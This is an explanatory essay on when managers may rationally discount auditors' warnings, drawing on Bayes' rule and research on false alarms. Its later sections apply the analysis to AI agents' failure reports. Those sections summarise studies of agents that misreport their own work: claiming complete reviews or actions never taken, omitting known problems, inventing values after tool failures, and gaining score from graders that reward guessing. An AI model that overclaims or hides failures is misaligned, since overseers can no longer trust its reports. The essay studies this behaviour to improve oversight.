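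*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* proposes that auditors switch between the roles of policeman and partner as circumstances require. One person may find this difficult, because a manager who has dealt with an auditor as a policeman will probably still see them that way when they return as a partner. An audit department could instead have one auditor advise the project team and another, who has not worked with the team, assess whether the project should continue. If the department is too small for that, the auditor can at least tell the project owner at the start that serious findings will go to the board, however well they get on.

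## When is it reasonable to discount a warning?

An auditor who warned about every project would be right about each one that failed, but his warnings would be useless to a manager. To judge how seriously to take a warning, the manager also needs to know how often the auditor warns about sound projects.

### How much should a warning change a manager's mind?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the chance that a project is failing once an auditor has warned about it:

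chance of failure after a warning = (*p* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the prior probability of failure, before the warning. The auditor flags a share *h* of failing projects and a share *f* of sound ones. The first bracket is the share of all projects that are both failing and flagged, and the second is the share that are flagged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 projects fail. A careful auditor flags 80% of the failing projects and 10% of the sound ones, which makes 24 correct warnings and 7 false alarms. A project he flags therefore has a 77% chance of failing (24 in 31). An alarmist auditor also flags 80% of the failing projects but flags 60% of the sound ones, which makes 24 correct warnings and 42 false alarms. A project he flags has a 36% chance of failing, only 6 percentage points higher than the average project.

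The right decision also depends on the money at stake. Suppose that a working system earns €60 million, as in the PENSION-VIEW scenario. Assume also that a failed system loses €40 million, and that stopping the project now earns and costs nothing. If *q* is the chance of failure, continuing is worth this much on average, in millions of euros:

60 × (1 − *q*) − 40 × *q* = 60 − 100 × *q*

This is zero when *q* is 60%, so the manager should stop if the chance of failure is higher and continue if it is lower.

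| | Careful auditor | Alarmist auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Failing projects flagged, out of 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Sound projects flagged, out of 70 | 7 | 42 |
| Chance of failure after a warning | 77% | 36% |
| Chance of failure without a warning | 9% | 18% |
| Average value of continuing after a warning | −€17 million | +€24 million |

A manager who continues after the alarmist auditor's warning will see the project fail more than a third of the time, but continuing is still the better bet. The warning is useful because it raises the value of investigating further. A test that showed for certain whether the project was sound would save €40 million in 36% of cases, so it would be worth paying up to €14.5 million for it, compared with €12 million before the warning.

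The break-even chance of failure is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss. If failure would cost €120 million instead of €40 million, the break-even chance would drop to 33%, and even the alarmist auditor's warning would be a good enough reason to stop.

The prior probability of failure matters just as much, and it depends on what counts as failure. Sarens and Nuijten cite industry surveys in which 19% of information-systems projects failed outright and another 46% ran late, went over budget or did not meet the customer's needs. The alarmist auditor's warning raises the probability of failure from 19% to 24% if only outright failures count, and from 65% to 71% if both groups do. The losses would differ too, since a late system is usually better than none. A company whose projects usually go wrong should therefore listen even to a rather poor auditor.

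Several weak warnings can also add up to a strong one. If five alarmist auditors each flagged the same project, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of failure would rise from 30% to 64%, above the break-even point of 60%. Five reports by one auditor, or by five auditors who relied on the same flawed data, would raise it much less.

### Was it a mistake to continue PENSION-VIEW?

Participants in the PENSION-VIEW experiments could not do this calculation because they had only one of the figures they needed, the possible gain of €60 million. Mr Johnson warned of "severe consequences for the company", but participants did not learn what these would cost, how often such projects fail, or how often Mr Johnson had been right.

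On the stated figures alone, continuing looks sensible. If an unreliable system merely earned nothing, the break-even chance of failure would be 60 ÷ (60 + 0), or 100%, so any chance of success would make continuing better than stopping. But the alternative in the scenario was to redirect the project rather than stop it, and a redirected project might still launch in time. The project was already under time pressure, and participants had to guess how long redirecting it would take. Either choice could therefore be reasonable, depending on how long a delay participants imagined and whether they pictured a few embarrassing errors or thousands of people planning their retirement around wrong figures.

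*Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* uses willingness to continue as a "proxy for the deaf effect", and its hypotheses refer to continuing "a failing course of action". But participants knew only that the auditor had found serious weaknesses in the testing. A participant who weighed the warning carefully and decided to launch would get the same score as one who paid no attention to it.

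The best defence of the measure is that the researchers used it to compare groups rather than to grade individuals. Because participants were randomly assigned, a clear difference between the groups shows that the description of the auditor influenced the decision, whichever decision was right. The researchers also argue that such an experiment is valuable for testing causes, not for reproducing a real organisation.

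This is a good defence of the claim that the auditor's reputation affects decisions, but it does not show that the people who continued were wrong, because the descriptions contained relevant information. A participant who reads that an auditor is untrustworthy has some reason to expect false alarms from him. Likewise, if most project owners redirect their projects in the same circumstances, that is some evidence that redirecting is wise. In the 2006 experiment, the less credible auditor tended to "cry wolf", so by Bayes' rule participants *should* have given his warning less weight.

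The experiments on gains and losses are better at revealing mistakes, because changing only the wording gives people no new evidence about the project. Researchers could also tell participants the prior probability, the auditor's record and the cost of failure, then compare each decision with the break-even point to see who was too quick to dismiss the warning and who was too easily alarmed.

### What case studies leave out

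Case studies avoid this problem because the projects really did go wrong. But researchers choose those projects for that reason, which makes ignoring a warning look worse than it was.

Suppose managers ignore all 66 of the alarmist auditor's warnings in the example. Forty-two of the projects succeed, and nobody has reason to investigate them. The other 24 fail. A researcher who asks the auditor about warnings that managers wrongly ignored will hear only about those 24, and each will sound like a clear case of deafness. Yet the managers earned an average of €24 million per project by continuing, and would have earned nothing by stopping all 66.

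The word "failing" in the definition of the deaf effect builds in this selection. Letting the Dutch auditors choose their own cases added to it, because a warning that came true is presumably easier to recall than one that didn't. Sarens and Nuijten also assumed that the messengers were well informed and objective, partly because they followed their profession's standards. Those standards are a reason to trust an auditor's competence, but they don't show how many false alarms he has given.

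The investigators of HealthCare.gov and Phoenix had the same difficulty. To judge how much weight the warnings deserved, they would have needed to know how many government projects received equally serious warnings but still launched successfully. This criticism is weaker for Phoenix, because even before the outcome was known, the pay centre's workload figures showed that the plan wouldn't work.

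### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Psychologists call it a cry wolf effect when false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Researchers often cite Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 work on it. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested for the effect in a game with a known best strategy.

Students at two American universities played 100 rounds for money. In each round, they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for some players and 75 for others, and everyone knew the loss would occur in about half the rounds. In each round, some players saw the exact probability of a loss, some saw advice on whether to pay, some saw both, and some saw neither. A player whose cost is 75 tokens should pay only when the probability of a loss is above 75%.

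When paying the 75 tokens was the best choice, players who saw the probability paid 88% of the time. Those who saw only the advice paid 62% of the time, even though the instructions said that following it would earn them the most money on average. Players who saw both paid 82% of the time.

The cry wolf effect explains part of this gap. Without a forecast, most players with the high cost took the risk, and most players with the low cost paid. Each wrong forecast reduced the odds that players would depart from this usual choice when a later forecast called for it, by an estimated 5% if they could see the probability and 9% if they saw only the advice. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) In a second experiment, explaining how the advice was worked out made little difference.

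Bolton and Katok's count of wrong forecasts includes losses the forecast failed to predict, so the players were not reacting only to false alarms. Still, the result suggests that auditors should give a probability where they can. An auditor who simply says "stop" will look wrong if the project succeeds, whereas one who says it has a 70% chance of failing has allowed for that possibility.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave participants a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, then asked them to decide whether to salt a town's roads before nights when ice might form. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, a press release about the experiment, compares two settings of the aid. The economically sensible setting recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of these recommendations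 (64%) were false alarms. A more cautious setting recommended it 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Participants were less likely to follow the more cautious setting's advice, though the effect was moderate.

The alarmist auditor's warnings are also false 64% of the time (42 out of 66). People should still follow the road advice, because salt is cheap compared with the damage ice can do, but a manager may reasonably disregard the auditor, because stopping a sound project gives up €60 million. A manager therefore can't dismiss an auditor just because most of the auditor's warnings are false.

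### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Forecasters worry that people will stop taking shelter, but researchers disagree about whether this happens.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. But the casualty figures don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

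In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events to ask what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's record of false alarms over about three years. If a county's proportion of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone there took any protective action were about 18% lower.

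However, the people interviewed had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated the frequency in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. These ratings also did not predict who took action. People may learn to distrust a siren without being able to say how often it has been wrong. But counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part.

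In surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's record of false alarms did not predict whether people reported taking protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely are more likely both to notice false alarms and to take shelter.

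The two surveys may disagree because of where and when the researchers questioned people. Trainor and colleagues chose events across the country and reached people soon afterwards, so the answers depended less on memory. Lim and colleagues' participants lived in counties where, on average, about 87% of warnings were false, and roughly 30% lived where every warning was false. Their survey was therefore not very sensitive, because it mostly compared high false-alarm rates with slightly higher ones.

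The researchers also disagree about the earlier road-salting experiment. Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against a cry wolf effect, because reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. LeClerc and Joslyn consider it evidence for one, because adding false alarms made compliance worse. People may tolerate false alarms up to a point and then lose patience, which could explain both results.

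False alarms probably reduce compliance in games where people see the result of every forecast. The effect is less certain in daily life, where people hear few warnings and may never learn what happened. Project owners probably fall in between, since they see how their own projects turn out but don't always learn whether the auditor's other warnings were right.

Tornado warnings are also less disruptive to obey than project warnings. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study said they felt relief and gratitude when a tornado did not come, and no more anger than during the warning. A manager is unlikely to feel grateful after delaying a sound project for three months because of an auditor's warning.

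When an alarm is more disruptive to obey, people may prefer to check it first. In the American town of Carnation, the evacuation siren has gone off falsely several times. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. Waiting could be fatal if the danger is minutes away, but a manager with several months until launch usually has time to check.

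### Judgement or deafness?

A manager can reasonably discount a warning and still see the project fail, so the outcome can't show whether the manager was deaf or reasonable. The manager's response when the warning arrived is more useful evidence.

**Did the manager examine the evidence?** Bayes' rule, as used above, treats a warning as a yes or no, but an audit report also gives reasons. If the manager can check those reasons, the auditor's record matters much less. The Phoenix executives did not need to trust anybody to see that the pay centre would be overloaded. A manager can't investigate every complaint and can reasonably skip a check that would cost more than it could save. But a manager who rejects a cheap check on a project worth millions, or who keeps cancelling meetings with the auditor, isn't weighing the warning at all.

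**Would any warning have changed the decision?** A manager who gives a warning little weight should still be able to say what evidence would change the decision, such as a failed test of a particular connection or a second opinion from an outside engineer. If nothing would change it, the auditor's credibility is irrelevant. It is best to settle this before the auditor reports, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to reject the evidence.

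It can be rational for a manager to ignore every warning. This may have been true at the Dutch insurance subsidiary, because its parent company was paying for the project. When a manager can't name any finding that would stop a project, the company should check whether the person deciding would bear the cost of failure and, if not, give the decision to someone who would.

A manager who dismisses a warning with "He always says that" is making a claim about how often the auditor flags sound projects. Someone can usually check that claim instead of assuming it, but they first need to agree on what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a justified warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. Only the second kind clearly counts against the person who gave the warning, since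 an auditor who correctly reports a 40% chance of failure will see most of those projects succeed.

The manager also has to count the sound projects that the auditor passed without a warning. Suppose that a new auditor is equally likely to be the careful one or the alarmist one in the example. The careful auditor flags 10% of sound projects and the alarmist flags 60%, so after one false alarm the new auditor is six times as likely to be the alarmist. But each sound project he passes is evidence that he is careful, because the careful auditor passes 90% of them and the alarmist only 40%. After two such projects, the odds are almost even again. People remember a false alarm much more easily than a review that produced no warning, so a manager who relies on memory will probably judge the auditor too harshly. A list of every project the auditor has reviewed, including those he passed, would correct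 for this.

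## Do people discount failure reports from AI systems?

Bad news can also come from an AI agent. This is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing code. It then reports to its overseer, the person who decides what to do with the work. A failure report is the agent's statement that it did not complete the task or that its work has a known defect. An overseer who receives one is in much the same position as a project owner who has just heard bad news from an auditor.

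Nobody seems to have tested directly whether overseers discount failure reports from AI systems, including in 2025 and 2026. A direct test would give people an AI agent's honest statement that it had failed, and record whether they investigated, gave up the task or used the work anyway. The nearest evidence is about automatic alarms, chatbots that decline to answer, and the habits of developers who use agents to write software.

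### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two kinds of trust. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not checking when it is silent. Someone overseeing an AI agent complies by acting on its failure reports, and relies on it by using its work unchecked when it reports no problem.

In theory, each kind of trust depends on a different kind of error. False alarms give people a reason to comply less with warnings, and missed problems give them a reason to rely less on the alarm's silence.

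*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help. The other three had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a problem. Half of the 80 trials had a real problem. One aid made no mistakes, one gave 32 false alarms, and one missed 32 of the 40 problems. Participants knew which kind of mistake to expect. The table shows how often they agreed with the aid.

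| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Correct silence | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| 32 false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| 32 misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

The participants who heard many false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones. They rejected most of the false ones, presumably because they looked at the gauge each time. But they controlled the ball worse than the group with the perfect aid, even while their aid was silent, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge although the aid never missed a problem. They were also worse at telling real problems from normal readings than participants with no aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

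Each of these faulty aids made only one kind of mistake, which is probably unusual in practice. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used cues that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures. They first saw a red cue if the system had classified the picture as containing a 3, and a green cue if not. When 5% of the red cues were false alarms, the students relied on the green ones. When 25% were, they gave the green cues no weight, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both cases. Making the green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red ones, but with 15 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

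If overseers behave similarly, an agent that often reports failures that did not happen will lead them to recheck its successes too. An agent that overstates how much it achieved or checked will make them doubt its successes, but they may still believe its failure reports. That would be reasonable, since an agent that tends to exaggerate its successes has probably not invented a failure.

However, the students could check a gauge in seconds, while checking an agent's work can take hours. An overseer who doubts a failure report and can't easily check it may ignore it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), an experiment on people who inspect products with the help of AI, offers some evidence that ease of checking matters. It found no harm from false alarms, presumably because the products had to meet a clear standard and had no harmless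 irregularities to confuse the inspectors. A failure report that points to one failed test should be similarly easy to confirm.

### False failure reports

Agents sometimes report that they can't do something when they can. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks, and found 6,623. In 3.1% of these, the agent had misstated which tools it had. One agent reported that it could not email anyone, although it had a connection to Gmail. In 4.5%, the agent stopped before the task was done. More often, in 10.3%, the agent reported actions it had never taken.

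These shares reflect what people choose to complain about. Mittal and colleagues found that the shares did not match how often users had experienced each problem. They also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of the failures, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. On a five-point scale of seriousness, misstating the available tools averaged 1.83 and stopping early averaged 2.35, both well below most other failures. False reports of completed actions were among the failures that users considered both serious and hard to notice.

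Users can learn to argue with failure reports after seeing false ones, even though a false report may seem like a minor nuisance. An overseer who once correctly insisted that the agent had access to email has some reason to object the next time too, just as a manager has reason to discount an alarmist auditor. The habit becomes harmful when the task really is impossible.

Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than those who only thought it could happen, and they were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues think experienced users have learned practical remedies. These users may also have got used to the failures, as the HealthCare.gov investigators thought CMS leaders had got used to bad news.

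People often deal with misleading reports by checking the work by hand. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, now always reviews the changed lines of code instead of trusting the agent's summary. This is a good defence against overclaiming, but an overseer who stops reading summaries will miss any defect that the agent admits only there.

### Chatbots that decline to answer

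Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how people feel about an AI system that reports it can't help. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with replies that two language models had generated beforehand. One group saw nine correct answers and nine wrong ones. In the other groups, two or four of the replies were refusals, with or without a brief reason, and half of the remaining replies were correct and half were wrong.

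Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.91 when there were only two refusals, but made no clear difference when there were four. Answers averaged about 1.9 points more than refusals, and wrong answers about 0.75 less than correct ones, so wrong answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals. Participants rated wrong answers 0.82 points lower for accuracy, so they had some idea which ones were wrong, but they apparently still liked getting an answer.

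The refusals did not lower participants' overall rating of the system's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. But participants also did not think its other answers were more accurate when it sometimes refused, although a system that refuses questions it can't answer correctly should be more reliable when it does answer.

These ratings measure satisfaction, and people can dislike a failure report but still act on it. The participants also had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question, and none of their work depended on the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people dislike admissions of failure than that they disregard them.

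*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports that users of AVA, an AI assistant for research on policy and development, had mixed feelings about its refusals. Some valued its honesty and rephrased their questions. Another said that if it kept answering "I don't know", "I'm just going to go and use Google". Looking elsewhere is a sensible way to act on the message, even though this user sounds hostile to it. However, people may stop using the honest assistant in favour of one that always answers.

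People also respond to milder admissions. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less confident in a language model's answer and less likely to rely on it. These users acted on the doubt, which is the opposite of the deaf effect.

People may find an unwelcome judgment harder to accept than an uncertain one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly reject AI judgments that confidently accuse someone. This is closer to the deaf effect, although accusing someone is very different from an agent admitting that its own work has failed.

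### Accepting too much

Some older research suggested that people lose faith in machines too quickly. The best-known paper, cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), found, in the words of its title, that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". If so, an agent that admits a mistake could lose its overseer's trust even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would.

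People were much more forgiving in recent experiments with language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI assistant argued for an answer that was sometimes false. When the assistant had been helpful on earlier questions, participants adopted its false answer in 96% of trials, and their confidence in that answer rose by 49 percentage points. When its record was mixed, they adopted the false answer in 71% of trials, and their confidence rose by 25 points.

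A poor record therefore reduced trust but didn't eliminate it. The experiment doesn't replicate the older work, because a language model can give arguments for its answer, while the older algorithms only produced forecasts. The statistical tests on false answers also seem to use only about a dozen participants for each kind of record. And the questions were hard enough that people averaged 49% in an initial survey, so they had little knowledge to help them reject false answers.

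A much larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI advice was wrong, and always let them decline to answer. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes made people follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

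*Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the usual terms "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little, often because of false alarms. Accepting an agent's false claim of success is misuse, and dismissing its accurate failure report is a form of disuse. The recent experiments provide good evidence of misuse when people can't judge an answer for themselves, but these experiments can't show whether the same people would believe an assistant that had just reported its own failure.

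### What developers read and what they skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent work, and they only skimmed its reasoning when they looked at it. They put more effort into planning the task and reviewing the result. But during review, several treated the agreed plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and several took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the agent's explanations and summaries for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding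 that the code "looked legit".

The amount of code encouraged these shortcuts, and developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. How carefully they read also depended on the project. One developer, whose code belonged to a larger system, approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

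The developers did notice failed tests. They used the failures to find code that needed review, then had the agent try again. An overseer will probably notice a failure reported this way, but one who is skimming could easily miss a sentence about an unfinished function halfway down a long summary. That overseer would resemble the Dutch managers who never took in the auditor's warning, rather than those who disputed it.

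Dhanorkar and colleagues did not study failure reports separately, so applying their findings to such reports is a guess. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users have become used to delegating larger tasks, which would make it harder to read everything.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the volume of material is only part of the problem, because agents also ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop thinking about what they approve. Someone who clicks through dozens of routine requests may do the same with one that mentions a serious problem. The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test it in an experiment, and they rely partly on the same developer interviews, which Passi helped to analyse.

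Overseers are more cautious about some tasks than others, though. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an agent for five everyday tasks and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Their trust fell most sharply, to 3.10, when the agent handled email, and their wish to approve its actions rose to 4.65. They did not respond this way to a higher-stakes task when they could verify the result. The students were evidently most careful about actions that other people would see and that they could not undo.

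Together, these findings suggest that people are most likely to trust an agent's report too readily when it reports success, the result looks finished, and they lack the knowledge to check it. They are most likely to discount a failure report when earlier ones were false or when it is buried in text they don't read. An overseer who badly wants the task done could make both errors with the same agent, accepting its reports of success too easily and disputing its reports of failure.

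There is much better evidence that people overlook AI systems' errors than that they discount the systems' failure reports. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of agent failures, has a category for errors that nobody notices until they affect later actions or other people. Overlooking such an error is an example of the deaf effect only if the agent reported it.

Overseers also have a reason to continue that project owners usually lack. Telling an agent to try again may take a minute, whereas redirecting a large software project can take months. Ignoring the first failure report may therefore be reasonable, particularly if the agent has succeeded on a second attempt before. It becomes less reasonable with each failed attempt, especially if the overseer can't tell whether a claimed success is real.

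### Do graders punish an admission of failure?

Human raters and automated graders also receive failure reports, and their scores can influence which behaviour developers encourage. In the satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected, people rated wrong answers clearly higher, on average, than refusals. But the raters did not know for certain which answers were wrong, and would probably have rated those answers lower if they had.

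An automated grader can have the same bias toward definite answers simply because of its scoring rule. Suppose it gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A system with a 10% chance of guessing correctly then earns an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know.

The grader can correct this by subtracting a penalty, *c*, for each wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that a guess is correct, guessing earns this much on average:

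*p* − *c* × (1 − *p*)

This is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). A system should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is one point, or more than 75% likely when the penalty is three points.

The penalty works only if the grader recognises wrong answers. Many automated graders are themselves language models, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a finding that they tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no correct answer for comparison. If such a grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and deducted nothing for the rest, the system with a 10% chance of being right would earn 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28 points by guessing, nearly three times the 0.10 points its correct answers are worth.

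These are calculations rather than measurements. Measuring directly would mean giving a grader two reports on the same unfinished task, one that admits the failure and one that claims success, and comparing the scores. No published study seems to have made this comparison for AI agents.

Some recent tests of agents are designed to reward honest reporting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act. Its grader gives credit to an agent that explicitly refuses, asks for clarification or points out the problem. An agent that does nothing and gives no explanation fails, because "a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on". Across 17 models, agents stalled silently in 17.8% of the runs in which they should have held back. If silence earned full credit, some models would score much higher on the test's combined measure. The largest gain mentioned is 24.1 percentage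 points, for Kimi K2.5.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that scores agents separately on task completion and trust. An agent loses on trust if it reports placing an order that it did not place. If it instead admits that it could not place the order, it presumably loses only on completion, so falsely claiming success can't earn it a higher score on either measure.

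## How should an overseer treat an AI agent's report that it has failed?

Like a manager judging an auditor's warning, an overseer judging an AI agent's failure report needs to know how often the agent admits real failures and how often it reports failures that did not happen. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents admit that their work is unfinished or wrong, and the results were mostly poor. There is very little evidence on false failure reports.

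### How accurate are agents' reports?

Agents often claim to have done more than they have. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models up to five review jobs each, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report what the review had covered. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 attempts. In 52.8% of these attempts, the agents claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap. They admitted it in only 19.6%.

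Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews were misleading 59% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-5.6-luna's. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in everyday work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions in which developers used coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

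Developers notice some of this misreporting. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 they found, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. These moments became rarer over time, but the share involving misreporting grew.

Agents also leave out problems that they have found. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and remaining risks. The model scored 52.0% when it read only the agents' reports and 92.7% when it read the full record. One agent had discovered that changing a password could cause a server error when the user returned on another device, but it did not describe this in its reports. More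 often, the reports mentioned a problem too vaguely for a reader to learn what had happened.

None of these studies measured how often agents report failures that didn't happen. Smyth and colleagues looked for admissions of incomplete work only in reviews that were incomplete, so they would not have counted an agent that covered every file and then wrongly said it had missed some.

### Why believe an agent that overclaims?

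An agent that often exaggerates its successes can still be believable when it admits a failure. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 300. It admits 150 of these failures and claims success on the other 150. It also wrongly reports failure on 14 (2%) of the 700 tasks it completed. The overseer receives 164 failure reports, and 150 of them (91%) are true. The other 836 reports claim success, and 150 of them (18%) are false.

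An agent that hides half its failures mainly makes its success reports less believable. Its failure reports remain believable as long as it rarely reports a failure that did not happen, so an overseer who finds out about the hiding would be wrong to discount everything the agent reports. The table shows what happens when each rate changes, with the chance that a task fails kept at 30%.

| Invented agent | Failures it admits | Successes it reports as failures | Failure reports that are true | Success reports that are false |
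|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 50% | 2% | 91% | 18% |
| One that hides more failures | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |
| One that often reports failure wrongly | 50% | 20% | 52% | 21% |

There is some evidence for this asymmetry. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed runs from AppWorld, a test in which agents do personal tasks such as shopping and sending payments. Some of the agents recorded either "success" or "fail" when they finished, and a program checked whether they had done the task. Advani's main finding is that agents reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs with a recorded status. The published counts also allow a comparison between reports of success and reports of failure.

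| Agent's report | Task failed | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 454 | 0 |
| "Success" | 1,425 | 589 |

All 454 of these agents' failure reports were true, even though 71% of their success reports were false. An overseer who ignored the failure reports because of the agents' overall record would have been wrong every time.

But this is only one set of runs, with older models such as GPT-4o, and the agents failed most of the tasks. The counts for the two agent designs also differ by two runs between Advani's tables, although the totals agree. More seriously, Advani does not explain whether the program could pass a run after the agent had recorded "fail". If it could not, the zero in the table is automatic and isn't evidence.

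The review jobs offer weaker support. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents reported. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77% of the defects, while agents that had seen part of every file missed 32%. An admitted gap was therefore a good sign that the review had missed something important, though part of the difference arose because agents admitted gaps more often on a job whose defects were especially hard to find.

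### When is a failure report less believable?

A failure report may claim that the agent did not finish, that the task is impossible, and that something in particular prevented it. The argument above works best for the first of these claims. An agent that gives up early is right that it did not finish, but may be wrong that the task is impossible. When the agent with a Gmail connection reported that it could not send email, its user could safely conclude that the email had not been sent, but not that sending it was impossible.

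Agents generally do not seem to give up too easily. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful attempt had used. They told nine models to judge whether each task was possible and to stop if it wasn't. Averaged across four sets of tasks, the rate at which models wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% to 73.9%. However, an agent that stopped at every task would get a perfect score on this measure. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) avoids this problem by including both tasks that agents should finish and tasks that they should decline while identifying the obstacle.

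An agent may also give a false reason. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested agents whose tools had failed to return a value. Depending on their instructions, the agents made up a value or invented a reason for withholding one in 10–25% of cases. An agent can also make an honest mistake. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent working on an audio program blamed a particular component for the silence, although its observations had not isolated the cause. An overseer who accepts the agent's diagnosis along with its admission of failure may spend hours repairing the wrong part.

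Failure reports are also less likely to be true when the tasks are easy. If the first invented agent failed at only 2% of its tasks, then over 1,000 tasks it would report 10 of its 20 real failures and about 20 that had not happened, so only about a third of its failure reports would be true.

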